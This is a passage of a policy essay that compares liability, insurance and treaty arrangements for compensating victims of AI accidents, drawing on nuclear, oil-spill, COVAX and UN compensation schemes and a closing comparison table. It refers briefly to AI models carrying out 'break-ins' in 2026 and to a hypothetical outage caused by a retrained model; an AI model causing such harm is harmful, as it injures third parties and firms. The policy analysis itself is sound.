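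This worked partly because one rich government was willing to pay for a limited number of victims. An international example is the compensation programme for COVAX, which supplied COVID-19 vaccines to poorer countries. The programme covered 92 countries and territories and was funded by a levy on each dose. People who suffered a serious injury had to show that a vaccine was the probable cause, but not that the manufacturer had done anything wrong. Those who accepted a payment gave up their legal claims.

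The programme tied payments to national income per person, so it paid less for a death in a poor country than for one in a richer country. That kept the cost down, but the same rule would be hard to defend in an AI fund that covered both Germany and Malawi.

### Proposals for AI developers

Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, argues for strict liability in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Courts would treat training and releasing advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with explosives, and developers would have to carry insurance. Because a developer cannot pay for a disaster that bankrupts it, Weil also proposes punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been catastrophic.

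Weil's proposal might matter in cases like the break-ins of 2026, where the models did little damage and ordinary compensation would have given developers only a weak incentive to be more careful. But a court would have to estimate the likelihood and cost of a disaster that never happened. The proposal would also probably need a change in the law, because American courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct.

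Lawmakers have proposed narrower versions. A 2025 Rhode Island bill, introduced by Senator Victoria Gu, would, broadly, have made developers strictly liable when an advanced model injured someone who was not using it, if the same conduct by a person would have been wrongful. In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would let people sue AI developers in federal court under product liability rules.

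Others want less liability. In June 2025 Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed protecting developers from some lawsuits over AI used by doctors, lawyers and other professionals if the developers published information about their models. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Dean Ball proposed that government-supervised private bodies certify developers that volunteer, and that certified developers be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse. Ball's plan could improve safety before an accident, but a victim of misuse would have to sue someone other than the certified developer.

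Strict liability would remove the dispute over fault but not the dispute over causation. In the hypothetical outage, the Californian laboratory could still argue that its model had caused no harm until the Singaporean firm retrained it.

### Compulsory insurance and a shared pool

Cristian Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) deals with that problem by copying the nuclear system. It proposes limited, strict and exclusive liability for developers of the most advanced models, together with compulsory insurance. This liability would apply to "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have done. Because it would be exclusive, victims would not need to work out how much other companies had contributed.

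Trout expects insurers to study the risks, monitor developers and press for better safety rules, as nuclear insurers have done. This is plausible because an insurer that may have to pay billions of dollars has good reason to inspect its customers. But somebody would have to decide what counts as a Critical AI Occurrence, and Three Mile Island shows how that decision can go wrong. If only the developer were liable, the German company in the outage would also have less reason to keep its approval step.

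Insurers may be unwilling to cover AI risks. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that several large American insurers had asked regulators for permission to exclude them from policies. In October it had reported that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for AI risks, although one source told the paper that the true figure was much lower. Even $300 million would cover only 0.3 per cent of the hypothetical outage's $100 billion cost.

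A shared pool could raise more. To match the American nuclear pool, ten developers would each have to promise about $1.6 billion, which is a lot of money but possible for the largest companies. To cover the whole outage, each would have to promise $10 billion. A smaller developer might go bankrupt, and the others would object to paying for a rival's mistakes.

In another 2024 paper, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout suggests that the government insure the losses that private insurers will not. Developers would have to pay fees based on experts' estimates of the risk. Careful developers would pay less, an advantage over a flat levy. But experts disagree widely about the risk of an AI catastrophe, so developers would probably challenge every estimate.

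### Europe's withdrawn proposal

The European Commission's proposal for an AI Liability Directive, published in September 2022, was much less ambitious. It kept the requirement of fault, but courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. In certain cases, courts would also have presumed that a company's fault caused what the system did, unless the company proved otherwise.

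The Commission saw no prospect of agreement on the proposal and formally withdrew it in October 2025. Industry groups had argued that the new product liability rules were enough. Axel Voss, the member of the European Parliament responsible for the proposal, opposed the withdrawal.

Those product rules do not cover services as such or a company's lost business. The withdrawn directive would have applied to both where national law allowed a claim, so factories that stood idle during the outage could have used it to get the German company's records. They would still have had to prove that the company was at fault.

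In July 2025 a study for the European Parliament by Andrea Bertolini, an Italian law professor, recommended going further by making a single operator strictly liable for each high-risk AI system. This amounts to channelling liability to the operator, so that victims would not have to trace the fault through a chain of companies. The operator could then seek a contribution from its suppliers, but it would recover little from one that was bankrupt or could not be identified.

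### A treaty on AI compensation

Fewer people have worked out terms for an international treaty. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI requires its members to provide remedies for human rights violations, but it does not create a fund or specify who pays for an accident.

A better starting point is a set of principles that the International Law Commission adopted in 2006 for dangerous activities that harm people across a border. Under these principles, each state should make the operator liable without proof of fault and require insurance or other security. It should also set up industry funds where appropriate, and ensure that more money is available if these fall short. The principles are not binding, and they cover only harm from an activity's "physical consequences". It is unclear whether that includes damage an AI agent does to foreign computers through the internet.

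For military AI, Rebecca Crootof's *War Torts* (2022) proposes that states pay for civilian harm in armed conflict even when the conduct that caused it was lawful. Civilians harmed by an autonomous weapon would not have to prove that it broke the laws of war, or explain why it did. The main objection is political, because states that fight often would have to accept a scheme under which they would pay most often.

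Whichever model governments chose, a treaty could take a long time. In 2010, governments agreed on the current version of a fund for hazardous chemical spills, and the IOPC Funds' director expects it to begin operating in 2027.

### What victims and the public would give up

The Security Council publicly called Iraq's invasion unlawful, but a no-fault fund might pay an AI company's victims without anyone establishing whether the company had ignored warnings. Many victims would accept that if the alternative were ten years in court. But other developers need to know what went wrong, so a fund should come with an independent investigation. Investigators could publish their findings even if nobody could use them to change an award.

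Most of these systems also give up full compensation. The American nuclear pool would cover about 16 per cent of the losses in the hypothetical outage, and the full oil-spill system about 1 per cent. The UNCC had no fixed limit on its awards, although payment depended on Iraq's oil revenue. But its claimants waited up to three decades, and a smaller payment within a year might have been worth more to many of them.

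The effect on deterrence depends on who funds the payments. Oil companies contribute to the 1992 Fund according to how much oil they receive, so a company that hires badly maintained tankers pays the same rate as one that hires good ones. The shipowner still pays first, so it keeps some incentive to be careful. An AI fund could likewise make the developer or operator pay the first few billion dollars and use a levy only for the rest. It should also be able to recover its payments from anyone who acted recklessly.

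### Would the United States and China join?

The United States and China have a mixed record with existing treaties. Both have joined the space convention. China belongs to none of the nuclear liability conventions listed by the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, while the United States belongs to the global supplementary one. The 1992 oil fund has 123 member states, but the United States is only an observer and China belongs only on behalf of Hong Kong. After the Exxon Valdez spill in Alaska in 1989, Congress wrote its own oil pollution law with a separate fund.

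The space convention probably attracted both countries because any state with a satellite could cause an accident and any state could suffer one. But a few countries have most of the leading AI developers, so they would expect to pay compensation far more often than they claimed it. The United States has already rejected global governance of AI, so it is unlikely to accept unlimited liability for its companies' accidents.

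A treaty that limited and channelled companies' liability would have a better chance. Supporters of the nuclear convention that the United States joined argue that it helps American exporters by making their liability abroad predictable. AI developers might want the same protection from lawsuits in many countries. A few have already accepted in the Paris Call that clear rules on responsibility would give companies legal certainty.

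Other countries could also start without either government. The oil treaties cover damage in a member state, whatever flag the tanker flies. Members also demand proof of insurance from tankers registered in non-member states when they enter port. A group of countries could likewise require any AI company selling services there to carry insurance, and charge their own large users of AI a levy for a common fund. If those users spent $500 billion a year on AI, a 1 per cent levy would raise $5 billion a year.

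The developers' home states could not veto such a scheme, though they might threaten trade sanctions over it. Its members could not collect from people who downloaded a model and ran it privately. The fund would have to cover the losses those people caused, as the oil fund does when nobody can identify the ship that caused a spill.

### How the arrangements compare with Resolution 687

| Arrangement | What starts it | What claimants need not prove | What remains open to dispute | Main weakness |
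|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution 687 | A Security Council vote after the invasion | That Iraq invaded, or that it acted unlawfully | Whether the loss was direct, and its value | Any permanent member can veto it |
| Space convention | Damage from a space object | Fault or a wrongful act | Whose object it was, causation, value, the claimant's gross negligence | The claims commission's decision may not be binding |
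| Nuclear conventions | A nuclear accident | Fault, or which supplier was to blame | Causation, value, exceptions such as war | Low limits, and some states with reactors have not joined |
| Oil-spill conventions | Pollution from a tanker | Fault or, if the fund pays, which tanker it was | Whether the oil came from a tanker, value, exceptions such as war | Uninsured ships, and a limit of about $1 billion at most |
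| Price-Anderson Act | A nuclear accident; the regulator's finding removes defences | Fault, if the regulator makes the finding | Causation, value, failure to limit the damage | The regulator's test may not fit the accident |
| September 11 fund | An Act of Congress after the attacks | Fault | Eligibility and value | It depends on a government willing to pay |
| An AI fund modelled on the oil-spill system | Harm from an AI system | Fault, or whose system it was | Whether AI caused the harm, and its value | Countries with leading developers may stay out, and private copies pay nothing |
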